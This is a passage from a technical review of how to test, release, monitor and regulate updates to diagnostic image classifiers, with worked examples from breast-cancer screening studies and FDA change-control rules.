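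*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, compares release rules in simulations with up to 32 subgroups of 512 cases each. A new version was allowed to lose at most 2 points in any subgroup. The simulated new version was 2.2 points worse in one subgroup and 8 points better in all the others, so releasing it was always an error. The table shows how often each rule released it in 20,000 trials.

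| Rule, applied to every subgroup | 1 subgroup | 8 subgroups | 32 subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed loss within the tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No significant harm found | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority shown | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Testing for significant harm worked worse as the number of subgroups grew. Avoiding false alarms across many tests requires stronger evidence of harm in each one, which makes real harm easier to miss. The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction. A candidate that is unacceptable in one subgroup can be released only if it passes the test in that subgroup, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other subgroups there are. The same reasoning applies when a candidate must pass on both sensitivity and specificity.

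The 99.7% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the harmful loss exceeded the tolerance by only 0.2 points. The rule that looks for significant harm would catch a very large loss more often, but it can still fail badly when the data are noisy. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The significant-harm rule then releases the candidate 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for the non-inferiority rule.

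This protection also causes good candidates to fail. When the simulated candidate was 1 point better in every subgroup, it passed the non-inferiority rule in 96% of trials with one subgroup, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 cases per subgroup, it passed in nearly every trial. A team should therefore choose in advance a few subgroups where a loss would matter most and collect enough cases for them. It can check the other subgroups for clusters of negative flips, but this check does not prove that the new version is safe for them.

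If a candidate fails, Zhang and colleagues keep the released version, which needs no test of its own because it cannot be worse than itself. In their tests on real data, they trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, continued its training, and blended the old and new weights to produce a candidate. Each digit was a subgroup with a tolerance of 3 points. The continued training used only the digits 0 to 4 in five runs and all ten digits in another five. All ten runs kept the old model, even though training on all ten digits raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9% and the blended candidates averaged about 95.5%.

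The tests had only 35 to 37 images of each digit and used Hoeffding's inequality, a worst-case bound that ignores how rarely the two versions disagree. With 36 images, the bound subtracts 41 points from the observed difference, so a candidate would have to be 38 points better to pass. That was impossible for digits on which the old model was more than 90% accurate. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 6,658 images per digit would reduce the subtraction to 3 points. An exact test based on flips would need far fewer images, but 36 would still be too few, because even with no flips the true loss could still be 8 points.

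Keeping the old version can harm patients. If it misses cancers that the candidate would find, more of them go undetected during each month of further testing. If a scanner upgrade has damaged its scores, the old version may be more dangerous than the candidate, and a comparison on images from the upgraded scanner should then clearly favour the candidate. A team can also release the candidate only on the devices where it has passed.

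### Labelling only the cases on which the versions disagree

Establishing the diagnoses accounts for much of the cost of a test. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), another unreviewed preprint, shows how to avoid most of that cost when the question is whether accuracy has changed. If two versions put an image in the same class, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes only from the images on which they disagree. A team can find these images without knowing any diagnoses.

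The difference in accuracy therefore cannot exceed the disagreement rate between the versions, r. If r is certainly below the tolerance e, the candidate passes without any labels. Suppose two versions disagree on 6 of 2,000 recent images, or 0.3%. The one-sided 95% upper limit for the disagreement rate is about 0.6%, so accuracy cannot plausibly have fallen by as much as 1 percentage point. An ordinary 95% limit loses its guarantee if the team checks the results after every image and stops as soon as they are good enough, so Balachandran uses wider limits that stay valid.

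If r is too high for this shortcut, the team labels some of the disagreements. Measuring the difference to within e takes a number of images proportional to r/e². Only a share r of these images are disagreements, so labeling just those takes a number of labels proportional to r²/e². With a disagreement rate of 5% and a tolerance of 1%, r/e² is 500 and r²/e² is 25. The actual numbers are larger by factors that depend on the required confidence, but the team still needs about one-twentieth as many labels as if it labeled every image. Balachandran also proves that no method with the same guarantees can do fundamentally better. The team must still run both versions on all the images.

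With this method, the team can also label only a random sample of the disagreements and weight the results. If it labels one in four, each labelled case counts four times. A second program can select the disagreements most worth labelling. If it selects poorly, the team wastes labelling effort, but the limits remain valid.

Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of models for text, documents and everyday photographs. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the 1,672 audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. In the 163 audits where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labelling every case. In the main experiment, the calculated limits excluded the true difference in one of 4,290 runs. The method detected 98.6% of the losses of 2 points or more within 5,000 cases.

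The high share of audits that needed no labels probably won't hold for retrained medical classifiers. Most of the tests changed only a model's last layer and kept its features fixed, and the harmless types of update typically had disagreement rates between almost zero and about 0.3%. Full retraining can produce a 10% disagreement rate, and the team could then skip labelling only if its tolerance were above 10 points, which is far too loose. Skipping labels is better suited to a new library or GPU type with unchanged weights. For the retrained classifier, labelling only the disagreements would still reduce the number of labels needed by about 90%.

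### Rare diseases, late diagnoses and missing biopsies

Balachandran's guarantee covers average accuracy, which is a poor measure for a rare disease. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and the released version finds 50 of them. A candidate version calls those 50 women negative and gives everyone else the same result as before. The two versions disagree on only 0.5% of women, so the candidate passes a check that uses no labels and tolerates a 1-point drop in accuracy, even though its sensitivity has fallen from 83% to zero.

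A limit on sensitivity has to take the frequency of the disease into account. The loss of sensitivity is at most

(share of all women whose result changes from positive to negative) / (share of all women with cancer)

When 0.6% of women have cancer, a team can guarantee that sensitivity falls by less than 5 percentage points only if fewer than 3 women in 10,000 change from positive to negative. Showing this with 95% confidence requires testing about 10,000 women and finding no such change. In screening, a team can therefore release a new version without labelled test data only if its results are nearly identical to the old version's.

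If the team labels only the cases on which the two versions disagree, it can count the cancers the candidate gained and lost, but it can't calculate the difference in sensitivity without the total number of cancers. If the candidate finds 8 cancers that the current version missed, but misses 12 that the current version found, its sensitivity is 6.7 percentage points lower with a total of 60 cancers and 1 point lower with a total of 400. The total includes cancers that both versions found or both missed, which nobody has labelled, so the team has to estimate it from another source, such as a cancer registry.

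Some diagnoses also arrive late. Feng, Emerson and Simon contrast ContaCT, which searches brain CT scans for a blocked large vessel, with GRAIL's blood test for early cancer. ContaCT's manufacturer could check the results against readings by neuroradiologists, but GRAIL's test needs up to 30 months of follow-up. Even then the diagnosis may be unreliable, because the test result influences what doctors do next and which cancers they find. For slow diagnoses, a team can use stored images from patients whose follow-up is complete. Those images may be several years old, so the team also needs recent images to check that the scores have not shifted.

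The most serious problem is that doctors rarely biopsy people with negative results. While a clinic follows the released version, it investigates the women whom that version calls positive, so the team soon learns of any cancers among them that the candidate would have missed. A cancer that only the candidate would have detected may stay hidden for years because nobody does a biopsy. This biases the comparison against the candidate. The bias is reversed if doctors follow the candidate while the released version runs silently.

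Balachandran's method lets the decision to seek a label depend on the image and the scores, but not on the outcome. Its guarantee no longer holds if a team labels cases only after a complaint or new symptoms. A sound design sends every disagreement, or a random sample of disagreements in each direction, for the same further examination. That examination can begin with another photograph or an ultrasound scan, which may settle many cases without a biopsy.

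If some diagnoses are missing, the team can count them in the way least favourable to the candidate. Suppose that biopsies have confirmed only 15 of the 20 cancers gained in the earlier example, which had 400 cancers in total and 12 lost. Without the other five gains, the lower bound falls from −0.3 to −1.4 points. The candidate still passes with a 5-point margin, so the missing biopsies do not affect the decision.

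### Small losses that add up

Small losses can add up over a series of updates until the model is unacceptable, even if each update was acceptable when compared with the version before it. If ten updates each reduce sensitivity by 1 percentage point, each stays within a 2-point margin, but sensitivity falls from 85% to 75%. Statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug had to be almost as good as the previous one.

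Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a series of updates with a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update looked like a reasonable trade-off, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower. When the simulated approval rule compared each candidate only with the latest approved version, both sensitivity and specificity ended far below their starting values.

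Comparing every candidate with the first version can let a much worse candidate pass after early improvements, because it may still beat the first version. For this reason, the rule performed worst in a second simulation, where the versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Comparing with the latest version gave the best average performance there, so neither comparison is best in every situation.

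The researchers therefore propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. Their procedures also limit the total risk of bad approvals over a period, since even a test with a 5% error rate will pass a bad candidate if a team runs it often enough. Every test uses up part of a fixed error budget. In the stricter procedure, the team gets that part back once the test is no longer recent. The more lenient one enlarges the budget after an update that is clearly better. Both prevented bio-creep in the first simulation while approving useful updates. The paper later appeared in the journal *Biometrics*.

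*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these error-control guarantees fail if the patients or the data change over time. A version that performed better on last year's patients may then be no better on this year's.

Balachandran also spreads an error budget over an unlimited series of updates. The k-th update receives a share proportional to 1/k², so the shares never add up to more than the total. The budget limits the chance that any update loses more than its tolerance. Balachandran argues that this rules out bio-creep, but it does so only in a narrow sense, because ten updates can still each lose 0.9 points under a 1-point tolerance, even if all ten decisions are correct.

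Zhang and colleagues suggest addressing this problem with either a fixed reference version or a limit on the cumulative loss. Both are easy to apply to image classifiers, because a developer can keep the old weights and run them on new images. A reasonable rule would let a candidate lose at most 2 points compared with either the released version or the best version ever released.

### Reusing the same test set

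Labelled medical images are scarce, so a team may want to test every candidate on the same ones. However, the best of many results is partly luck. If 20 candidates are all exactly as good as the released version, and their observed differences from it are independent with a standard error of 1.4 points, the best candidate will look about 2.6 points better on average. If the developers then build on that candidate and test on the same images again, they gradually adapt the model to the peculiarities of those images.

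*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA, 2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases and kept adjusting the model in whichever direction had passed. The initial model was the best possible one, so every change made it worse. An ordinary test, applied each time, approved at least one harmful change in 75% of simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by an average of 0.025.

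Non-inferiority tests can still let a harmful version through when many candidates are tested. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, each slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and tested each one separately. Releasing any candidate that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate for each test by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. Developers can instead compare any number of candidates on development data, then test only the one they choose on the sealed data.

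*Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits* (2021) recommends using each test set only once, while admitting that this is difficult when data are scarce. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the cost. To measure the accuracy of T successive models to within ε, with a total error probability of δ and a fresh test set for each, a team needs

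T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

labelled cases. With ε at 5 points and δ at 5%, one model requires about 740 cases and ten models about 12,000. If the developers had fixed all ten models before seeing any results, about 1,200 cases would have been enough for all of them together. This is a worst-case formula for the accuracy of each model, and paired comparisons can need fewer cases, but the ratio shows how expensive it is to learn from each result before building the next model.

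A reusable holdout avoids the need to collect new test cases for each new version. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes how to check many successive models on one held-out set, using ideas from differential privacy. Such methods add random noise to the reported results, so that developers learn about general performance but little about individual test cases. Gossmann and colleagues developed such a method in 2021 for the AUC of classifiers that keep changing. But according to Feng, Pennello and colleagues, these methods are impractical for many medical applications, because their guarantees require either very large test sets or so much noise that the results lose much of their usefulness.

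The researchers instead propose telling the developer only whether each candidate passed. The next candidate can then depend on the test data only through earlier passes and failures. The number of possible pass/fail histories doubles with each test, so 15 candidates make 32,767 possible tests. Dividing the error budget equally among them would leave almost nothing for each. They avoid this by passing a successful test's share of the budget on to later tests and by accounting for the similarity between the results of successive model versions.

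In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 candidate updates, most of them real improvements, the equal division approved an average of two updates and ended with an AUC of 0.75. The best new method approved an average of 5.5 and reached 0.80, but it requires the developer to describe in advance how updates would be made if nobody looked at the test results. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive care data, with a model that predicted dangerously low blood pressure and a test set of 500 admissions.

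A regression test suite needs case-by-case review, which a team can't do if the test reports only a pass or a failure. The team can instead review flips on the open part of its reference set and use the sealed part only for the final decision. If the team opens the sealed cases to find out why a candidate failed, those cases join the open part, and the next final test needs new sealed cases.

### The BRIDGE gate

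Some teams have no labelled cases to spare for a sealed set. For them, Sunaryono proposes BRIDGE, a rule for accepting or rejecting an update with the labels already available. His paper, from October 2026, is another unreviewed preprint. BRIDGE works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled cases into three parts.
2. Choose the best candidate on two parts and compare it with the current model on the third. Repeat this until each part has served once for the comparison.
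3. Combine the three comparisons and redraw the cases at random 20,000 times, calculating the gain each time.
4. Accept the update if at least 95% of these gains exceed 0.005, or half a percentage point. Then choose the final candidate again using all three parts.

The main measure was the weighted F1 score, which combines, for each class, the share of true cases found and the share of predictions that were correct, and gives larger classes more weight. Sunaryono checked every accepted update on data held back from the start and called the update a false improvement if the updated model was no better than the old one.

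| Collection | False improvements, accepting any apparent gain | False improvements with BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| Synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 further datasets | 25.6% | 1.0% |

Small apparent gains were the least reliable. Between 38% and 64% of the updates that seemed to gain half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that seemed to gain more than 2 points.

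Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the candidate on one set of data and judging it on another, not from the details of BRIDGE. Other rules that do this, including a simple held-out set, had false-improvement rates of 0% to 3%. A team that can spare some cases for a held-out set may do about as well without BRIDGE.

The evidence for medical image classifiers is also indirect. All the tests used tables of numbers, and a typical update changed the decision threshold or combined the model with two others. None of the tests involved retraining a deep network on images. Sunaryono wrote down his plans before each experiment but did not deposit them with an independent registry. The clinical experiment repeated an earlier one that had failed his criterion, with 200 trials per task instead of 100. He had already used 18 of the 39 supporting datasets to design the method.

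The 5% cut-off is not a confidence limit, because the random redraws do not repeat the choice of candidate and the final candidate may differ from the three tested at the gate. Sunaryono's formal bound on false improvements holds on average over many tasks like his synthetic ones, so it gives no guarantee for a particular hospital's update.

BRIDGE requires a new version to improve, so it would reject a necessary software correction that leaves accuracy unchanged. Passing the test also doesn't show that a version is safe in every respect. When a disease is rare, the weighted F1 score depends mostly on healthy people, so it could rise while sensitivity falls. Sunaryono repeated the clinical comparison with measures that give more weight to missed cases, but a diagnostic classifier would still need separate non-inferiority tests for sensitivity and specificity.

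## What happened to scores after updates in breast screening

Breast screening offers the best evidence on how updates affect a diagnostic classifier. Screening programmes keep mammograms for years and cancer registries record who was later diagnosed with cancer, so researchers can score old images with a new version and check the results against those diagnoses. In the published cases, a software update on the X-ray machines disturbed the results far more than a new version of a classifier did.

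### When the classifier changed

Larsen and colleagues scored 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations with Transpara 1.7 and again with version 2.1. The examinations came from 47,840 women who attended two centres between 2009 and 2018. Two radiologists had read each examination at the time. Screening had found 737 cancers, and doctors diagnosed 200 interval cancers within two years.

The newer version separated women with and without cancer better. Counting only cancers found at screening, the AUC rose from 0.949 (95% confidence interval 0.939 to 0.959) to 0.976 (0.970 to 0.981). With interval cancers included, it rose from 0.908 (0.896 to 0.920) to 0.928 (0.917 to 0.938). (The paper's abstract misprints the 0.896 as 0.986.)

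The table shows how many examinations each version put in the top risk group, 10. Larsen and colleagues report rises and falls in individual scores only for the cancers.

| Examinations | Number | Top score, 1.7 | Top score, 2.1 | Rose to top | Fell from top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 737 | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) | 58 | 11 |
| Interval cancers | 200 | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) | 23 | 24 |
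| False positives of human reading | 3,071 | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) | – | – |
| All examinations | 117,709 | 11,963 | 12,605 | – | – |

Among the screen-detected cancers, 58 rose and 11 fell, a split far too uneven to be chance by McNemar's test. Part of the gain could still come from version 2.1 giving the top score to 642 more examinations. If version 1.7 had also given the top score to its 642 next-highest examinations, all of them would have come from its group 9, which held 13,334 examinations and 45 screen-detected cancers. It would have gained about two cancers if they were spread evenly through that group, and more if they were concentrated near the top. But 16 of the 58 cancers that rose had been in groups 1 to 7, which a slightly lower cut-off would not have reached.

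Those low groups matter most to a programme that wants to read low-risk mammograms only once, or not at all. Version 1.7 put 32 screen-detected cancers in them, and version 2.1 put only 10. The number of interval cancers in them rose from 61 to 67.

The number of interval cancers in the top group stayed about the same, but 47 of the 200 women moved into or out of it. In 20 of the 24 cases that dropped out of it, both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal. For those 20 women, a top score from version 1.7 would have been the only warning. Nobody knows whether anyone would have acted on it, or whether the tumour was visible at the time.

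In three of the 11 screen-detected cancers whose scores fell, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Ten of the 11 were invasive, and six of those were grade 3, the most abnormal grade, compared with nine of the 45 invasive cancers of known grade whose scores rose. Ten cases are too few to show that version 2.1 is worse at finding aggressive tumours, but a specialist should review negative flips like these before release. Larsen and colleagues found no obvious reason why the scores of particular cancers rose, and they call it surprising that any fell.

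Radiologists had already found all the screen-detected cancers without the software, so the 47 additional top scores among them are not additional detections. The best hint of a real benefit is that in 23 of the 58 cancers whose scores rose, one radiologist had seen nothing suspicious, so a high score might have settled a doubtful case. Radiologists had also already recalled the 3,071 women with false positives, so the 189 additional top scores in that group are not additional false alarms. High scores could make a radiologist less willing to dismiss a harmless finding, but a study of old mammograms can't measure how radiologists would respond to them. The study also did not check whether the newer version's marks were on the tumour, and all the mammograms came from one model of Siemens machine.

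A trial is needed to show what happens to patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which used Transpara 1.7, one radiologist read examinations in groups 1 to 9 and two read those in group 10. This screening found cancer at a 29% higher rate than standard double reading. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the newer version might do even better, which is plausible but untested. After the update, the same workflow would have sent 642 more of the Norwegian examinations to a second reader.

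### When the mammography equipment changed

In the Scottish study mentioned in the section on regression testing, researchers used the same version of a commercial classifier, Mia 2.0.1, on all the mammograms. These came from 55,916 screening attendances in the Grampian region between 2016 and 2019, and were taken on five Hologic machines of the same model. During that period, the clinics upgraded the software on four of the machines, each on a different date.

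With a single threshold for the whole period, Mia's monthly recall rate would have roughly tripled after the upgrades, from 8–13% of women to 24–39%. Each machine's rate jumped when that machine got its new software. This timing strongly suggests that the upgrades caused the rise, because a change in the season or in the women attending would have affected all the machines at once.

The radiologists' results changed little after the upgrade. The first reader's monthly recall rate was 4% to 7% before it and 3% to 8% after it, and sensitivity and specificity stayed about the same. A clinic that relied on its staff to notice a problem with the images would have missed this one.

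Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, physicists who test mammography equipment, describe the Scottish upgrade in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (2026) as a change in sharpness that people could hardly see. The manufacturer's notes for the upgrade also list a higher dose for breasts up to 50 millimetres thick and optional changes to how the software displays the breast edge and implants. It is not known which of these changes moved Mia's scores. Mackenzie and colleagues put the rise at about fourfold and identify the new software as version 1.10.0.412, while the Scottish paper reports a threefold rise and identifies it as version 1.8.

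The audit also shows how often a classifier may receive images made with unfamiliar settings. Mackenzie and colleagues collected image headers from 498 British mammography systems over about a year. Each of the seven machine models was in use with two to seven software versions. Dose settings on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard dose. In a separate set of Hologic images collected over 14 years, machines in the same group of software versions had up to five different combinations of processing settings, so the version number doesn't fully describe how a machine produced an image. The audit did not run a classifier on any mammograms, so it doesn't show how many of these differences would change a result.

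### Recalibrating the threshold

When scores shift but still rank patients well, a team can often correct the classifications by changing the threshold, without retraining the model. In Scotland, Mia's developer replaced the original threshold of 0.1117 with 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it. The table compares the results on 45,444 examinations not used to choose the new thresholds.

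| | Original threshold | New thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
| Screen-detected cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |

Most of this fall in recall had little to do with the upgrade. Only 18% of the mammograms in the study were taken after it, so even if Mia had recalled every one of those women, the original threshold must have recalled more than a third of the others. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on this model of machine. The recalibration therefore corrected both a threshold that had never suited the clinics and a shift in scores when the equipment changed.

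The new thresholds spared 16,033 women a recall but left 21 more cancers unflagged, or one for every 763 recalls avoided. They flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, though a retrospective study can't establish how many of those women would have been diagnosed earlier. So few women with cancer had been screened on the upgraded machines that the researchers had to give the developer 35 additional cases for calculating the thresholds. A clinic that discovers a shift in its second week has to act before it has such cases.

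*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's mammography program in London, where it ran silently alongside normal screening. Until diagnoses arrived, the team used the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, as a stand-in for accuracy. The program's recall rate was to be at most 2 percentage points above the first human reader's, and the predicted number of cases going to arbitration, where further readers settle disagreements, was to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. The recall rate was at first well above its target at both screening services, so the team raised the program's thresholds.

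| | Program, before | Program, after | First reader, before | First reader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

The first service ended exactly at the 2-point limit. The second was still 5.3 points above its first reader, so one adjustment was not enough. Recall varied a lot from week to week, and more of the women screened after the change had cancer. A change in the mix of women screened can therefore look like a software fault or hide one.

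The deployment covered 9,266 women, of whom 73 had a cancer found at screening, far too few to measure how many more cancers the program would miss with the new thresholds. Because nobody acted on the program's results, the study also can't show whether using it would have helped or harmed these women.

A team can recalibrate without diagnoses by choosing the share of women to flag and setting the threshold from recent scores. If it has 2,000 examinations from the upgraded machine and wants to flag 6%, it sets the threshold at the 120th-highest score. With this many examinations, sampling error means the true share could be anywhere between about 5% and 7%. The method assumes that the new patients are as likely to have cancer as the old ones. If they are at higher risk, the threshold will be too high and more cancers will go unflagged. The team should therefore check the threshold against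 confirmed cancers from the same machine and software once it has enough.

Changing the threshold cannot help a classifier that ranks mammograms poorly. In the Swiss study of ProFound AI, Blum and colleagues found that giving each of three devices its own threshold cut the share of flagged mammograms by almost a third, to 12.7%, while overall sensitivity rose slightly, to 85.4%. On the Philips device, sensitivity reached only 77.1%, compared with 94.3% for the radiologists. That estimate is rough, because it rests on 35 cancers, and probably too high, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women. They reasonably suggest that a programme may have to stop using the classifier on such a device. Even a helpful recalibration creates some new misses. With device-specific thresholds, the classifier caught four screen-detected cancers that it had missed with the common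 threshold, but missed two that it had caught.

### Standard test cases after each update

A team that cannot wait for its own patients' diagnoses can use cases whose diagnoses are already known. One British source is PERFORMS, a set of tests that every reader in the national breast screening programme must take. According to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*, each test contains 60 examinations with normal, benign or abnormal findings, and readers get individual feedback.

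Larsen and colleagues cite one earlier comparison of successive versions of a mammography classifier, *Keeping AI on track* by Taib, James and colleagues (2025). It ran two versions of Lunit Insight MMG on ten PERFORMS tests (600 cases in total) and compared their results with those of more than 1,200 people who took the same tests between 2012 and 2023.

| | Older version | Newer version | Human readers |
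|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.94 | – |
| Specificity | 87.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| Sensitivity | – | 88.7% | 83.2% |

The two versions did not differ significantly in AUC or sensitivity. A large loss in either is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Many individual results could also have changed despite the similar totals, as happened with the Norwegian interval cancers.

The main advantage of these tests is that a programme can rerun them soon after each new version arrives. Like any test on stored images, they can't detect changes in the clinic's own equipment. Mia would have passed such a test after the Scottish upgrade, even though its recall rate in the clinics tripled. The tests also can't show whether radiologists who see the new scores make better decisions.

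### What to record and watch after release

The Scottish researchers traced the jump in recall to the upgrade by going back through the image headers. A clinic can avoid this search by storing, with each unrounded score, the classifier's version and threshold, and the imaging machine's identity, model, full software version and processing settings. Copying the complete version string prevents confusion like that over the Scottish upgrade. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that manufacturers keep the processing settings in different parts of the header, and that entries can be missing or wrong, so someone should check the log against the machines.

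A clinic can run a new classifier version in silent mode alongside the released version for a few weeks. This gives the same kind of comparison as the Norwegian study, but on current patients and equipment. Most diagnoses will not yet be known, so the early results are mainly the score distributions and the cases on which the versions disagree. Any upgrade to the clinic's X-ray machines should happen at another time and start with a single machine, so that the others serve as a comparison, as they did by accident in Scotland.

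After release, the clinic needs to know how much variation is normal. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to borrow statistical process control from manufacturing, which sets limits around a process's usual behaviour and investigates anything outside them. For a recall rate that is normally p, common limits for a batch of n examinations are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

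Suppose a classifier normally flags 11% of the 200 women examined on one machine each week. The limits are 4.4% and 17.6%. A jump to 30%, about the size of the one in Scotland, would almost certainly exceed the upper limit in the first week. A rise to 13% is much harder to detect, because the clinic would have to pool about 2,200 examinations to bring the upper limit down to 13%.

Each combination of machine and software version needs its own chart. If one of five equally busy machines jumps from 11% to 30%, the clinic's average rises only to 14.8%. The clinic should also plot the median score and a high percentile, since scores can drift for some time before many of them cross the threshold. Real recall rates vary more than the formula allows for, because the mix of women screened changes from week to week, so a team should test its limits on past data before relying on them.

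Recall charts can show a shift in scores, but they can't show a loss of accuracy if the recall rate stays the same. For example, a classifier could start missing some cancers and flag an equal number of additional healthy women. Checking for this requires diagnoses, which accumulate slowly. The researchers who evaluated Google's program estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. At the rate in their London deployment, finding that many would take roughly 19,000 to 25,000 examinations, and the interval cancers take years longer to appear.

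Feedback from radiologists arrives sooner. In the Moscow programme, Vasilev and colleagues collected 8,406 responses from 33 users, who agreed with the software 79.2% of the time. A sudden fall in agreement would be worth investigating, but steady agreement is weaker evidence because a radiologist who misses the same cancer as the software will record agreement.

In *Post deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) advises departments to make one person responsible for monitoring and to send regular updates to the clinical director. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of software for tissue slides, recommends setting warning and stop limits in advance, and retraining only after an investigation has found the cause. For a mammography classifier, crossing the warning limit could prompt a check of the image headers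 and a sample of recent cases, while crossing the stop limit would suspend the classifier on that machine.

A clinic can safely suspend the classifier only if it has a working alternative. For a faulty classifier update, that means keeping the previous version installed with its thresholds, because combining the old weights with the new threshold would create a combination that nobody has tested. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that clinics sometimes cannot reverse an equipment upgrade. In that case, the clinic needs enough radiologists to read that machine's mammograms without the classifier until it finds a threshold that works or concludes that none will.

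## What medical device rules require when a model changes

A manufacturer may need a regulator's permission to release a new version even if that version passes all the manufacturer's own tests. In both the United States and the European Union, this depends mainly on how much the change could affect safety or performance, and on whether the regulator approved the change in advance. Neither jurisdiction requires a new version to give every patient the same score as the old one.

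### When the FDA must review a changed model

Most diagnostic image classifiers reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called its predicate. New types of device with low or moderate risk take the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval.

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to its intended use. Because of the word "could", a manufacturer can't skip the 510(k) just because one test set showed no harm. For devices with premarket approval, 21 CFR 814.39(a) is stricter and, with some exceptions, requires a supplement to the approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Retraining can change many individual results,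 so a retrained classifier will often need a new submission.

Smaller changes need no submission, but the manufacturer must still document them under the FDA's quality rules, which since February 2026 have consisted largely of the international standard ISO 13485. The manufacturer must therefore record a new image library even if every score on the reference set stays the same.

A change can need a new 510(k) even if it doesn't affect the diagnostic task. IDx-DR checks photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and was the first system of its kind to give a result without a doctor reading the images. Its manufacturer later submitted a 510(k) to replace the part of the software that checks whether photographs are good enough to analyse. The manufacturer tested the new version on stored images of 850 people from the original clinical study, according to the public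 summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who got a result, of 850 | 819 (96.4%) | 809 (95.2%) |
| Sensitivity among people with a result | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
| Specificity among people with a result | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 553 of 614 (90.1%) |
| Disease found, of all 203 people who had it | 85.2% | 84.2% |

Sensitivity appears to rise, yet the new version found two fewer people with the disease. The usual calculation leaves out people who get no result, and the new version gave no result to eight people with the disease, compared with five before. These people may still be diagnosed, because the device's instructions tell staff to retest or refer anyone without a result. The new version did better at the first attempt, before any eye drops to widen the pupils, analysing the images of 552 people instead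 of 533. The summary gives only totals, so it doesn't show how many individual results changed.

The submission was dated September 2021, and the FDA cleared the new version in June 2022. Waiting nine months for each update would make frequent retraining impractical.

### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main American law on medical devices. It allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain:

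- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance each should reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

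A reviewer can assess a planned change such as "retrain the same network on new photographs from the three supported cameras", but "improve the model over time" is too vague. A plan can cover both manual updates by engineers and automatic updates by the model.

The FDA recommends that test data represent the intended patients and clinics, stay separate from the data used to build the model, and generally come from several sites that supplied none of the training images. It uses "tuning data" for what machine-learning developers call a validation set, and reserves "validation" for proof that a device works as intended. A manufacturer that reports "validation accuracy" from its tuning data could therefore mislead a reviewer.

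The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria, which can include a non-inferiority margin, and the FDA reviews them with the plan. The guidance sets no numerical limit on lost sensitivity or specificity. Whether a model passes can depend on how a criterion is worded. IDx-DR's original study had a target sensitivity of 85.0% and observed 87.4%, with a 95% confidence interval that started at 81.9%. The same result would have failed if the rule had required the lower end of the interval to exceed 85.0%.

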